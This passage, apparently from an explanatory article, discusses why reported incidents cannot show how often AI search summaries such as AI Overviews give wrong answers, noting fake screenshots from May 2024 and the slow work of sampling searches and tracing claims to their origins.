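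The record can also exaggerate how common errors are. Many of the most popular screenshots from May 2024 were fake, and some real errors came from people who tried dozens of odd searches to find one. Neither critics nor companies can therefore use the number of reported incidents to show how common or rare errors are.

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of real searches and check every answer, including those that look fine. The audits of AI Overviews come closest, but most compared answers with an answer key or with the linked pages. To find jokes and hoaxes that the linked pages present as fact, researchers would also have to trace each claim to its origin, which is slow. For a single company, Elliott and his colleagues had to search for its executives, call phone numbers in four countries, read the website's code and look up its domain record.
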